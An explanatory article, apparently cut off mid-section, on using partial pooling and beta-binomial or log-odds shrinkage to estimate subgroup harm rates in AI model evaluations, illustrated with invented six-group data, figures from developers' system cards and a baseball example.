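# Partial pooling of subgroup harm rates in AI model evaluations, and joint estimation with benefit measures

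## What is a subgroup harm rate, and why is it hard to measure in a small group?

A subgroup harm rate is the share of an AI model's responses to one group of people, or in one kind of use, that count as harmful under a stated definition. Developers and outside auditors estimate these rates by giving the model a set of prompts, or collecting answers it has already given to real users, and having people or software label each response. An evaluation can include thousands of responses but only a few dozen for a particular group, which is too few to estimate that group's harm rate precisely. Partial pooling is a statistical method that estimates the rates of all the groups together, so that the estimate for a group with few cases also draws on data from the others. A bivariate model estimates each group's harm rate jointly with the rate at which the AI model gives that group what it needs.

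### Slices, harm rates and success rates

A slice, or subgroup, is a part of the evaluation data defined by a demographic attribute, a combination of attributes, or a kind of use. Researchers call reporting results by slice disaggregated evaluation, and they usually do it because averages conceal differences. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper on model leaderboards, lists domains, demographic groups and user intents among what overall scores obscure. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, examined 15,555 health conversations that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. About one in five was high-risk, but the share was 40% to 48%, depending on the country, among questions about particular conditions and their care, and 8% to 12% among requests for general health information.

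There, an LLM judge (a language model that labels responses) scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as "high-risk" if its lowest score was 3 or below. The authors describe that cut-off as their own convention. When the judge also saw what users had disclosed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness, the high-risk share among conversations with such a history rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, although the responses were the same.

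A harm rate depends on how harm is defined as well as on the model, and the definition can determine whether groups appear to differ at all. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, took social media posts about suicidal thoughts and distress, added a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm straight" at the top, and gave them to six models. One measure was the share of responses with at least one flaw on a 29-item risk rubric. With one small exception, that share differed by no more than 2.4 percentage points between marginalized and majority identities. A second measure was the share of responses that blamed the writer's distress on the disclosed identity when the post gave no reason to. On one set of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 4.6% of responses to marginalized identities and 0.5% of responses to majority ones.

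The benefit measure, or success rate, is the share of responses in a slice that do what the user needed. A response can both help and harm, or do neither, so the success rate is not simply one minus the harm rate. A chatbot may explain correctly how to take a medicine but leave out a dangerous interaction with a drug the user mentioned. It may also refuse to answer and neither help nor harm anyone. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people rate chatbot responses on several qualities at once. Participants judged 20.8% of the responses they found emotionally aware to be toxic as well. The researchers deliberately chose a model without safety filtering, so the overlap is probably smaller for a current commercial assistant.

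### Whose group is it?

The phrase "demographic slice" can refer to the user, to the person a response is about, or to the person who rates the response.

Participants who donated their ChatGPT conversations reported their age and gender, so the conversations can be grouped by either. In Nigeria, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a high-risk rate of 27.7% in women's conversations and 10.0% in men's. In the other three countries, they could not distinguish the women's rate from the men's.

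Other studies group responses by the people who appear in them, rather than by who made the request. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models for short stories whose main character had one fixed attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and recorded which other attributes the models added. A panel of 247 people then judged whether the recurring pairings reinforced harmful stereotypes. Every model produced between 20 and 45 pairings that the panel considered harmful, such as Jewish characters with financial professions.

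The rater's group also matters, because it can change the label. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalyses existing collections of safety ratings. In six of them, the cultural zone of a rater's country helped to predict the rating even after allowing for standard demographics such as age and gender. The paper estimates that about 10% of items would pass as safe if raters from some cultural backgrounds were missing.

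These distinctions affect what "too few cases" means and how to fix it. Adding female users produces more responses to women. Opinions from additional female raters may improve the labels on existing responses, but they give no further evidence about how the model treats female users.

### Six groups of users

The numbers below are invented. They represent an evaluation of a health assistant with six user groups, in which a reviewer marked each of 2,315 responses as successful or not and as harmful or not.

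| Group (invented data) | Cases | Successes | Harms | Success rate | Raw harm rate | Exact 95% interval for the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 960 | 24 | 80% | 2.0% | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| B | 600 | 468 | 15 | 78% | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.1% |
| C | 300 | 225 | 9 | 75% | 3.0% | 1.4% to 5.6% |
| D | 150 | 117 | 3 | 78% | 2.0% | 0.4% to 5.7% |
| E | 40 | 28 | 3 | 70% | 7.5% | 1.6% to 20.4% |
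| F | 25 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.0% | 0.0% to 13.7% |

A raw rate is the true rate plus sampling error, the chance error from seeing a limited number of cases, so the raw rates alone don't show that group E is by far the worst served or that group F is perfectly safe. One harmful response more or less moves E's rate by 2.5 percentage points and A's by less than a tenth of a point. The standard deviation of the sampling error, s, measures its typical size. It shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. If the true harm rate were 2% in both groups, s would be about 0.4 points in A and 2.2 points in E, which is about as large as the rate itself.

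The last column gives exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which contain the true rates compatible with the observed counts. If E's true rate were 1.6%, three or more harms in 40 responses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer would be equally rare if the rate were 20.4%. Any rate between those two could plausibly have produced the observed count. For F, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 13.7%, the rate at which 25 harmless responses in a row would occur 2.5% of the time.

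We therefore can't tell from these counts whether E or F has the higher harm rate, or whether E differs from the rest. The overall rate, 54 harms in 2,315 responses or 2.3%, lies inside all six intervals, and a group of 40 with a true rate of 2.3% would show three or more harms about 7% of the time. With six groups, one such result is not very surprising. But a true rate of 15% in E is just as compatible with the data, so an auditor who dismissed the 7.5% as noise might be ignoring a serious problem.

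Group E's 40 responses also divide by success and harm together:

| Group E (invented data) | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| No success | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 3 | 37 | 40 |

The reviewer found harm in 2 of the 28 successes (7.1%) and in 1 of the 12 failures (8.3%). Success and harm are therefore nearly unrelated in this group, with a within-response correlation, r, of about −0.02. Three harms are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, and moving a single response to a different cell could change the sign of r.

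### How groups get so small

When a subgroup has only forty cases, the cause is usually the number of groups the responses are divided among, rather than careless test design. An evaluation of 3,000 responses that divides users into six age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups has 60 combinations. If users were spread evenly, each group would have 50 responses, and a harm rate of 2% would yield one harmful response per group. Real users are not spread evenly. If an ethnic group makes up 10% of them and an age band 5%, the women who belong to both will account for seven or eight responses. Adding an attribute with four values would raise the number of groups to 240. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of evaluation practice, notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially and treats covering all their intersections as infeasible.

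In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 5,000-patient medical data set with only six Hispanic women over 80. They say analysts tend to leave such groups out or merge them with other small groups into a category like "other". Either way, the results don't show the group's own rate.

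Large collections of real conversations have the same problem. The ChatGPT study had 1,252 participants, but only 107 in Pakistan contributed health conversations, and 21 of those were 36 or older. Only about six of the 21 would be women, if women were as common among them as in the whole Pakistani sample. Several conversations from one person are also weaker evidence than the same number from different people, so a count of conversations can overstate how much evidence there is about a subgroup.

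Researchers who write the test themselves can give every user profile the same number of cases. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safer for Whom?* by pairing each of 97 questions from an eating disorder forum with 16 short user biographies. But each biography disclosed only two of the three attributes under study (race, gender and body mass index), and a test with invented profiles cannot measure how often real members of a group ask such questions or receive a harmful answer.

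### Three ways to estimate the rates

An analyst could estimate the harm rate separately for each of the six invented groups. Group E then gets 7.5% and group F gets zero, but both figures are largely due to chance. The analyst could instead pool all six groups and report 2.3% for each. That figure is stable, but using it for every group assumes there are none of the differences that the evaluation was supposed to look for.

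Partial pooling lies between these extremes. It moves each group's estimate from its raw rate toward the average, which is called shrinkage. The estimate for A, with 1,200 cases, hardly moves, while those for E and F move a lot. How far they should move also depends on the between-group spread, which is how much the true rates differ between groups. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) apply this reasoning to AI testing in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They point out that estimates from a group's own labels are imprecise where labels are few, and they use small area estimation, the branch of survey statistics that deals with this problem.

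The method uses two concepts from Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown rate before anyone looks at the group's own data, and a posterior is the distribution after taking those data into account. As a simplified example, suppose a group's true harm rate can only be 2.5% or 10%, with prior probabilities of 80% and 20%. Group E had three harms in 40 responses, which would happen about 6% of the time at the lower rate and 20% of the time at the higher. Weighting these by the prior probabilities raises the probability that E has the higher rate from 20% to 45%. For F, which had no harms in 25 responses, the same calculation lowers it to 3%. The prior hardly matters for A, because 24 harms in 1,200 responses all but rule out a rate of 10%.

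The 80% and 20% in that example were arbitrary. In partial pooling, the prior comes from the other groups. If most of them have harm rates near 2%, a rate near 2% becomes more credible for E as well. This requires an assumption called exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect one group's true rate to be higher or lower than another's. If E consisted of people with a rare illness that the assistant was known to handle badly, the rates of the other five groups would be a poor guide to E's.

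A group's success rate may also provide information about its harm rate. Group E has the lowest success rate of the six groups and the highest raw harm rate, and C comes second on both counts. If groups that the model serves poorly also tend to be the ones it harms (a negative between-group correlation, written ρ), then E's 28 successes in 40 are evidence about its harm rate, though not strong evidence, since the exact interval for E's success rate runs from about 53% to 83%. The near-zero correlation in E's own table is not evidence for or against this tendency, because it describes how success and harm are related among E's responses rather than how their rates are related across groups.

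## How do AI audits and system cards divide their results today?

Partial pooling requires the number of cases and the number of harms for every slice. A joint model also requires the number of successes, preferably counted on the same responses. The main public source of such data is the system card, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model before release. Similar documents are called model cards, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). System cards contain many rates, but an outsider can seldom recover all three counts from them.

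### Topics, languages and ages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November. The card's main harm test uses harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 slices. The headline figure is a single rate across all of them, with 94.67% of responses not helping with the requested harm. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the rate was higher, at 99.53%, because the model there follows standing instructions called a system prompt. The card also gives separate rates for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, each averaged over the languages.

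An average like this can hide a large change in one area. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 percentage points below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances, but gives no rate for them. If the 16 areas had equal weight, Fable's rate on illegal substances would have to be more than 13 points lower than Opus 5's to account for most of the gap.

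Languages are a similar case. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. In February, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it began to report how much less accurate a model is in several low-resource languages (those with little text to learn from) than in English. Readers can therefore compare languages on accuracy, which is close to a benefit measure, but the only harm rate they have is pooled across languages.

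OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the clearest division by a user attribute, a separate evaluation for users under 18 in six categories such as self-harm, emotional reliance and eating disorders. But OpenAI applies stricter rules to teenagers than to adults in some of these areas, so the same response can count as harmful for a 15-year-old and acceptable for a 30-year-old. It also ran the teenage tests with its under-18 protections in place and its general benchmark without system-level safeguards. The difference between the two rates therefore would not show whether the model treats teenagers worse.

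Anthropic's bias evaluations divide the data in yet another way. One is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which covers attributes including age, race, gender and disability. In one of its questions, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organize a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. If the text doesn't make this clear, the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is positive when the model's errors lean toward stereotypes and negative when they lean away from them. Anthropic reports scores of 0.03% for the ambiguous questions and −0.91% for those with a clear answer, each combining all attributes. A bias of +3% on age and −3% on disability would cancel out in such a score. Even a full breakdown by attribute would not give a harm rate for older or disabled users, because the attributes belong to the people in the questions.

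The political test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposing sides. A grading model checks whether the two answers are of comparable depth and quality. Without a system prompt, 98.3% of pairs met this standard. Pairing detects unequal treatment efficiently because both sides get the same task. Although the test is fairly large, it covers 150 topics with an average of nine pairs each, which is a small sample for judging whether the model is even-handed on a single topic such as healthcare. In a topic with nine pairs, one uneven pair would lower the score by 11 percentage points.

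Developers of general-purpose models often don't know who their users will be, which is a reason not to divide results by user group. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one can prescribe a fair outcome for a system with so many uses. It proposes instead to specify the processes that providers and deployers should follow. The provider of the model behind the health assistant may have no information about the six invented groups, but the deployer can ask its users or consult its own records.

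### Harm and refusal on different prompts

A model can avoid harm by refusing everything, so developers also test whether it answers legitimate requests. Anthropic uses a second set of prompts that covers the same 16 policy areas and seven languages but contains only harmless requests. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai. The instructions that cut the harm rate from 5.33% to 0.47% came with slightly more refusals.

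For four topics, Anthropic reports both results separately. These are the figures for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, with harmless rates converted into harm rates:

| Topic | Harm rate on harmful requests | Refusal rate on legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 0.02% | 0.17% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0% | 0.45% |
| Disordered eating | 0.57% | 0% |
| Elections | 0% | 0% |

These results don't establish a trade-off between harm and refusals, even though each is highest in a topic where the other is zero. Four topics are far too few to estimate a between-group correlation, and the margins of error are large (±0.34 points for the 0.45% and ±0.36 for the 0.57%).

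More prompts of this kind would not help estimate the within-response correlation, because no response is graded for both success and harm, so nobody can count how often the two occur together. They evidently do, since Anthropic's examples of failures on illegal substances include a response that declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative, and these responses are harms under its definition. A nurse at a needle exchange might also call some of them successes. If a reviewer had marked each response for both, as in the invented data, those would fall into the same cell as the two responses to group E that were successful and harmful.

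Not refusing is also a weak measure of success, since a model can answer and be wrong. OpenAI uses a somewhat broader measure in a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, but the two results again come from different sets of requests. Its health results instead combine performance and safety in a single score from HealthBench, a public test of both in health conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 after an adjustment for length. A model that became more helpful but less safe could keep the same score.

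### Test rates and real-world rates

Even a rate for the right slice may differ from the rate users experience. OpenAI built its main safety test, the Production Benchmarks, from difficult conversations drawn from real use, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The company warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic" and gives a similar warning about the tests for teenagers.

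The selection also affects comparisons between slices. Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary conversations about self-harm and 1% of those about violence, but the self-harm prompts in the test are harder. Self-harm will then have the higher failure rate in the test because of how OpenAI chose the prompts. Comparing two models on the same prompts, as OpenAI intends, is much more reliable.

In Anthropic's tests with longer conversations, a simulated user tries over several messages to lead the model into harmful behavior, and a grader applies a different rubric for each risk area. Anthropic therefore advises against comparing scores across areas. The different rubrics are also a reason not to pool the scores without adjustment. Exchangeability would be hard to defend, since a strict rubric is a known reason to expect a higher failure rate.

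Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, while OpenAI, in its simulated mental health conversations, reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. The share of messages will usually be higher. If 98% of messages comply and violations occur independently, about 67% of conversations with 20 model messages will have no violations.

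The best example of an estimate of real-world rates is a simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. From these, it forecast about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the forecasts with that model's actual behavior. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more in the rarer categories, mostly in line with what chance would produce.

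OpenAI tested each category for a change between the two models at a significance level of 0.1, without correcting for the number of tests. Two changes met this threshold. Violations involving sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and violations in mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. If there were no real changes, testing ten independent categories this way would produce at least one false alarm up to 65% of the time. Partial pooling is one way to address this, because it shrinks chance differences between categories before anyone picks out the largest.

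Rates this low make user groups very hard to study. At 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns, it takes about 116,000 turns to find ten. For a group that accounts for 1% of traffic, a random sample would need nearly 12 million turns to find that many. The difficult prompts in the Production Benchmarks yield more failures for the same effort, but they don't show how often those situations arise. The simulation also excludes users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, and these users may not be spread evenly across groups.

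### Counts, margins and zeros

Anthropic gives margins of error for most of its safety results but no case counts for individual policy areas or languages, except for the election test, which used 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. Without a system prompt, the model responded safely to 99.67% of the harmful requests, or all but one, with a margin of ±0.66 points. That margin extends above 100% because the usual formula works badly for rates near 0% or 100%. An exact interval for the failure rate runs from nearly zero to 1.8%.

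Several other models score 100% on this test, with no margin. Zero failures in 300 requests are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.2%, by the same reasoning that gave group F an upper limit of 13.7%. The usual formula returns a margin of zero when there are no failures, so a perfect score appears to be the most certain result in the table.

When a result includes a margin of error, a reader can estimate the sample size from it. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt, with a margin of error of plus or minus 14 points. If this is a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 47 independent conversations, not many more than group E has. The previous model, Mythos 5, scored 54%, and Anthropic reasonably describes the two as comparable.

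Repeated runs make the effective sample size harder to determine. On its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its model tests, Anthropic (2026) describes a coding test with 61 harmful and 61 permitted requests, each run ten times. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. If every run were independent, the 610 harmful runs would give the refusal rate a margin of about ±3 points. If the model always responded to a given request in the same way, there would be only 61 independent observations and the margin would be ±9 points. The actual margin lies between these values, so an analyst who entered 610 cases into a pooling model would shrink the estimate too little. The same problem applies to the new influence-operations test in the Fable card, which has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each.

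A breakdown without counts or margins of error can be hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra causes unwanted outcomes while doing office work on a computer, with and without a policy that tells it when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, the overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from 0.0% to 0.3%. OpenAI's table gives only percentages, so a reader can't tell whether the policy makes some outcomes slightly more likely or those increases are noise.

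### Dropping, merging and reporting small groups

Auditors who divide their data by user group must decide how to handle the smallest groups. Herlihy and colleagues observed that analysts tend to leave these groups out or merge them. The six invented groups illustrate how much this choice can affect the results.

The same data can suggest a problem or not, depending on how an auditor reports small groups. An auditor who reports only groups with at least 100 cases drops E and F. The published harm rates then range from 2.0% to 3.0%, and the assistant seems to treat everyone about equally well. Another auditor might merge E and F into "other", which gives 3 harms in 65 responses, or 4.6%, with an exact interval from 1.0% to 12.9%. This is higher than the rate of any remaining group, although all three harms occurred in E. With a minimum of 200 cases, the auditor would also have to merge D into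 "other", and the rate would fall to 6 in 215, or 2.8%, which is below group C's.

Evaluators sometimes merge categories for reasons other than sample size. OpenAI combined hate and harassment in the GPT-5.6 card because the two categories overlapped. That is a sensible reason, but the combined result could show no change if a model became worse on one and better on the other, and it cannot be compared directly with earlier results for the separate categories.

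The remaining option is to publish the raw rates, 7.5% for E and 0.0% for F. This omits nothing, but it encourages readers to rank the groups, and the two with the least evidence rank worst and best. Ratios are worse. E's raw rate is 3.75 times A's, which sounds alarming even though the difference rests on three responses, and no group has a finite ratio to F because F's rate is zero.

### How much harm can an audit miss?

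Suppose that a group makes up 1% of an assistant's users and receives harmful responses 15% of the time, while everyone else does so 2% of the time. An auditor draws 400 responses at random and passes the system if fewer than 3% are harmful, which means 11 at most. The overall harm rate is 2.13%, and the system has an 85% chance of passing. If the group's harm rate were also 2%, the chance would be 89%. The group's harm rate is more than seven times as high as everyone else's, but it lowers the chance of passing by only four percentage points.

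Dividing this audit's results by group would not reliably reveal the harm. The sample would contain about four responses to the affected group, and in 55% of such audits none of them would be harmful. The auditor has to collect more responses to that group specifically.

How many more depends on the size of the difference. In the next table, the rate for everyone else is again 2%. The auditor reports a slice as worse only if its harm count is so high that a slice with a true rate of 2% would reach it at most 2.5% of the time.

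| Cases in the slice | Harms needed for a finding | Chance of a finding if the true rate is 5% | Chance of a finding if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2% | 16% |
| 25 | 3 | 13% | 75% |
| 40 | 4 | 14% | 87% |
| 150 | 8 | 48% | over 99% |
| 600 | 20 | 98% | over 99% |

With 40 cases, an auditor would probably notice a rate of 15% but would miss a rate of 5% about six times out of seven. Going from 25 cases to 40 hardly helps the auditor detect the 5% rate, because the number of harms needed for a finding also rises, from three to four. Group E had three harms in 40 responses, one fewer than a finding requires.

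These probabilities are for a single slice. An auditor who examined 60 slices by this rule would sometimes report one that was no worse than the rest, and a stricter rule to prevent that would miss more of the slices that really are worse. More data would help with both problems, but getting 600 cases from a group that makes up 1% of users would take a random sample of about 60,000 responses or a deliberate effort to recruit members of the group.

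## How does partial pooling estimate a harm rate?

An auditor who cannot collect 600 responses for a small group can still estimate its harm rate by also using responses for other groups. The standard model for counts combines a binomial and a beta distribution, which amounts to adding imaginary cases to each group's data.

### The beta-binomial model

Suppose a group's true harm rate is p. If its responses are independent, the probability of y harms in n responses is proportional to

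p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y)

This is the binomial part. A beta distribution then describes how the true rates vary from group to group. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions. Both consist of powers of p and 1 − p, so the exponents simply add up, and the posterior is another beta distribution, with parameters α + y and β + n − y. Its mean is the pooled estimate:

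pooled rate = (α + y) / (α + β + n)

*Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) applies this formula to the crime rates of towns. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same statistical model to estimate how often a language model succeeds at different kinds of task.

The Beta(α, β) prior acts like an earlier sample with α harmful responses and β harmless ones. Beta(5, 195) acts like 200 earlier responses with a harm rate of 2.5%, a round figure close to the overall rate of 2.3% in the invented data. Group E had 3 harmful responses in 40. Adding these to the prior gives a pooled rate of 8 in 240, or 3.3%. Beta(1, 39) has the same average but acts like only 40 earlier responses, so E's pooled rate would be 4 in 80, or 5.0%.

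| Group (invented data) | Cases | Raw harm rate | Weight on own data, prior worth 200 cases | Pooled rate | Weight on own data, prior worth 40 cases | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 2.0% | 86% | 2.1% | 97% | 2.0% |
| B | 600 | 2.5% | 75% | 2.5% | 94% | 2.5% |
| C | 300 | 3.0% | 60% | 2.8% | 88% | 2.9% |
| D | 150 | 2.0% | 43% | 2.3% | 79% | 2.1% |
| E | 40 | 7.5% | 17% | 3.3% | 50% | 5.0% |
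| F | 25 | 0.0% | 11% | 2.2% | 38% | 1.5% |

The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mean. The raw rate gets a weight of n / (n + κ), where κ (kappa) is the prior strength, α + β, and the prior mean gets the rest. *MESD* (2026), a measure of whether explanations of a model's predictions are equally stable across intersectional groups, uses the same weight for its small groups.

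A's estimate hardly changes under either prior. F had no harmful responses, but with the stronger prior its estimate is slightly higher than A's, because 25 harmless responses out of 25 are weaker evidence of safety than 1,176 out of 1,200.

The pooled estimates are still uncertain. With the stronger prior, E's harm rate has a 95% probability of lying between 1.5% and 5.9%. With the weaker prior, the range is 1.4% to 10.7%. The exact interval from E's own data ran from 1.6% to 20.4%, so pooling mostly lowers the upper limit, and the stronger prior lowers it more.

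### Estimating the prior strength

The two priors imply different amounts of variation between groups. Under Beta(5, 195), 95% of groups have true harm rates between 0.8% and 5.1%, and the between-group spread is 1.1 percentage points. Under Beta(1, 39), the range is 0.1% to 9.0% and the spread is 2.4 points. Choosing a prior strength therefore means estimating the spread, which is meant to be done from the data. If the raw rates vary more than chance would explain, the true rates probably differ.

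For each of the six groups, we can square the gap between the raw rate and the overall 2.3%, then divide by the sampling variance expected at a rate of 2.3%. If all the true rates were equal, the six results would add up to about 5 on average. They add up to 6.6, of which E contributes 4.7. The method of moments, a standard way to convert such an excess into a spread in the true rates, gives about 0.5 percentage points, which corresponds to a prior worth about 930 cases.

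That figure is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If E had one harm fewer, the sum would be 3.2, less than chance alone would produce on average. The estimated spread would then be zero and the prior infinitely strong, so every group would get the same rate. If E had one harm more, the prior would be worth only about 210 cases. A single response in the second-smallest group can make that much difference because there are only six groups, and the larger ones happen to have similar rates.

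The same problem occurs in animal research, where scientists estimate a beta prior from the control groups of earlier experiments. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) notes that the estimated variance between experiments can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. When past experiments seem not to differ, the method produces a prior that is far too strong.

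Having more groups helps to estimate the prior strength, but the estimate can still be imprecise with 18 groups. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, fits the beta-binomial model to the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in 1970. The 80% interval for the prior strength runs from about 25 to 225. At 25, a player's own record counts about twice as much as the prior, while at 225 the prior counts five times as much as the record.

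The six groups provide some evidence about how strongly to pool. With the mean fixed at 2.5%, their counts are about 13 times as probable under the prior worth 200 cases as under the one worth 40, and five times as probable again if all groups have the same rate. This is mostly because A, B, C and D all have raw rates between 2% and 3%. The argument for shrinking E strongly therefore depends on how similar those four groups are to each other, and it is a good one only if E is exchangeable with them.

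### The normal model on the log-odds scale

The other common model uses log-odds instead of rates. The odds of harm are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 2.5% has odds of 1 to 39 and log-odds of −3.66. The model assumes that the groups' true log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

Log-odds suit rare harms because they have no lower limit. A normal distribution of rates with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points would give about 15% of groups a negative harm rate. This cannot happen on the log-odds scale, where a difference between groups multiplies the odds of harm. If τ is 0.5, a group one standard deviation above the average has 1.65 times the average odds of harm, whether the average is 2% or 0.02%.

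To fit the model with simple formulas, an analyst first converts each group's counts into log-odds and a standard error, as Stan's *Meta-analysis* guide does for clinical trials. The sampling error, s, is now approximately

s = √(1 / harms + 1 / harmless responses)

The weight on a group's own data is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

and the rest goes to μ. A group counts for more if its own estimate is precise or if groups differ a lot. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), which starts from the same normal model, adds a useful qualification: the information in a group's estimate may stop growing even as the number of cases rises, as it can with repeated runs of the same prompts.

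For E, s is 0.60. This table shows its pooled rate for three values of τ, with the average again at 2.5%:

| Between-group spread, τ (log-odds) | Range containing 95% of groups' true rates | Weight on E's own data | E's pooled harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1% to 3.0% | 3% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% to 6.4% | 41% | 3.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.4% to 15.4% | 74% | 5.6% |

Group D has nearly four times as many cases as E, but its s is almost the same, at 0.58, because it also had three harms. When harms are rare, the precision of the estimated log-odds depends almost entirely on the number of harms.

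This creates a problem for F, which had no harmful responses. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and s is infinite too. A common fix is to add half a harmful and half a harmless response to the group. For F, that gives a rate of 1.9%, with such a large standard error that it makes little difference. But for a group with five responses, the fix would give a rate of 8.3% and pull the estimates up, even though all five were harmless.

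Analysts can avoid this by keeping the binomial distribution for the counts and using the normal distribution only for the true log-odds. A count of zero then needs no correction. With τ at 0.5, F's pooled rate is 2.4%, and E's is 3.9%, the same as with the approximation. The posterior has no simple formula in this version, so software has to compute it numerically. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose this version in *HiBayES* for AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute.

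The choice between the beta and log-odds models can also affect the estimates. In the baseball example, the players' estimated batting averages range from 0.22 to 0.32 with the beta prior, but only from 0.24 to 0.29 with the normal prior on log-odds. The two analyses also used different priors for the amount of variation, so the shape of the distribution is not the only cause of the difference.

### What James and Stein proved

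Shrinkage can be justified without assuming that the true rates come from a common distribution. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that using each group's own average is not the best method for estimating three or more averages at once. In 1961, Willard James and Stein gave a formula with a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are.

Chance usually makes raw rates more spread out than true rates, because groups with extreme results tend to have had some luck, good or bad. Moving all the raw rates toward a common point corrects for this on average. The amount of variation in the data determines how far to move them.

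The original formula assumes normal errors of equal size. A later version by Mary Ellen Bock allows for groups of different sizes. Each group keeps the following share of its distance from a point chosen in advance:

1 − (number of groups − 2) / (sum of squared distances, each divided by s²)

If that point is 2.5%, the sum for the six groups is 6.4, and each group keeps 1 − 4/6.4, or about 38%, of its distance from that point. E's rate becomes 4.4%. A, with 1,200 cases, also keeps 38%, so its rate rises from 2.0% to 2.3%. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), who introduced the *SureMap* method for estimating a model's performance by subgroup, object to this equal treatment because larger groups' rates should move less toward the shared point. The beta-binomial and normal models do take group size into account.

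The most important limit is that the guarantee covers only the total error across groups, so it doesn't ensure a better estimate for every group. In Bock's version, the total weights each group's squared error by the precision of that group's estimate, so an error of one percentage point in A's rate counts 30 times as much as the same error in E's. The theorem also assumes normal errors, which is a poor assumption with 25 responses and a harm rate near 2%.

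In the baseball data, we can see which players' estimates improve with pooling and which get worse, because we know how the players did in the rest of the season. Measured against those later results, the beta-binomial estimates have a little over a third of the total squared error of the raw averages. They are closer for 15 of the 18 players, practically unchanged for one and worse for two. Thurman Munson had 8 hits in 45 at-bats, an average of 0.178. The model raised this to 0.23, and his later average was 0.316. Both players whose estimates got worse were below-average hitters whose early averages the model raised. Ellie Rodriguez, for example, had an early average of 0.222, which the model raised to 0.25, and his later average was 0.226. The five players with the lowest later averages all have pooled estimates above those averages, which matters to an auditor looking for the group with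 the worst results.

### Borrowing from related groups

All the estimates so far move toward one average, which wastes information when groups share attributes. If an evaluation includes only a few older women, its results for younger women and older men are probably more relevant to them than its results for younger men. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) make this argument for medical AI in *Model-based metrics*. They expect a representative US sample of a few thousand people to include only a few dozen Black men aged 39 to 52, but more Black men of other ages and more men of that age from other groups.

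An additive model does this by dividing a group's log-odds of harm into parts:

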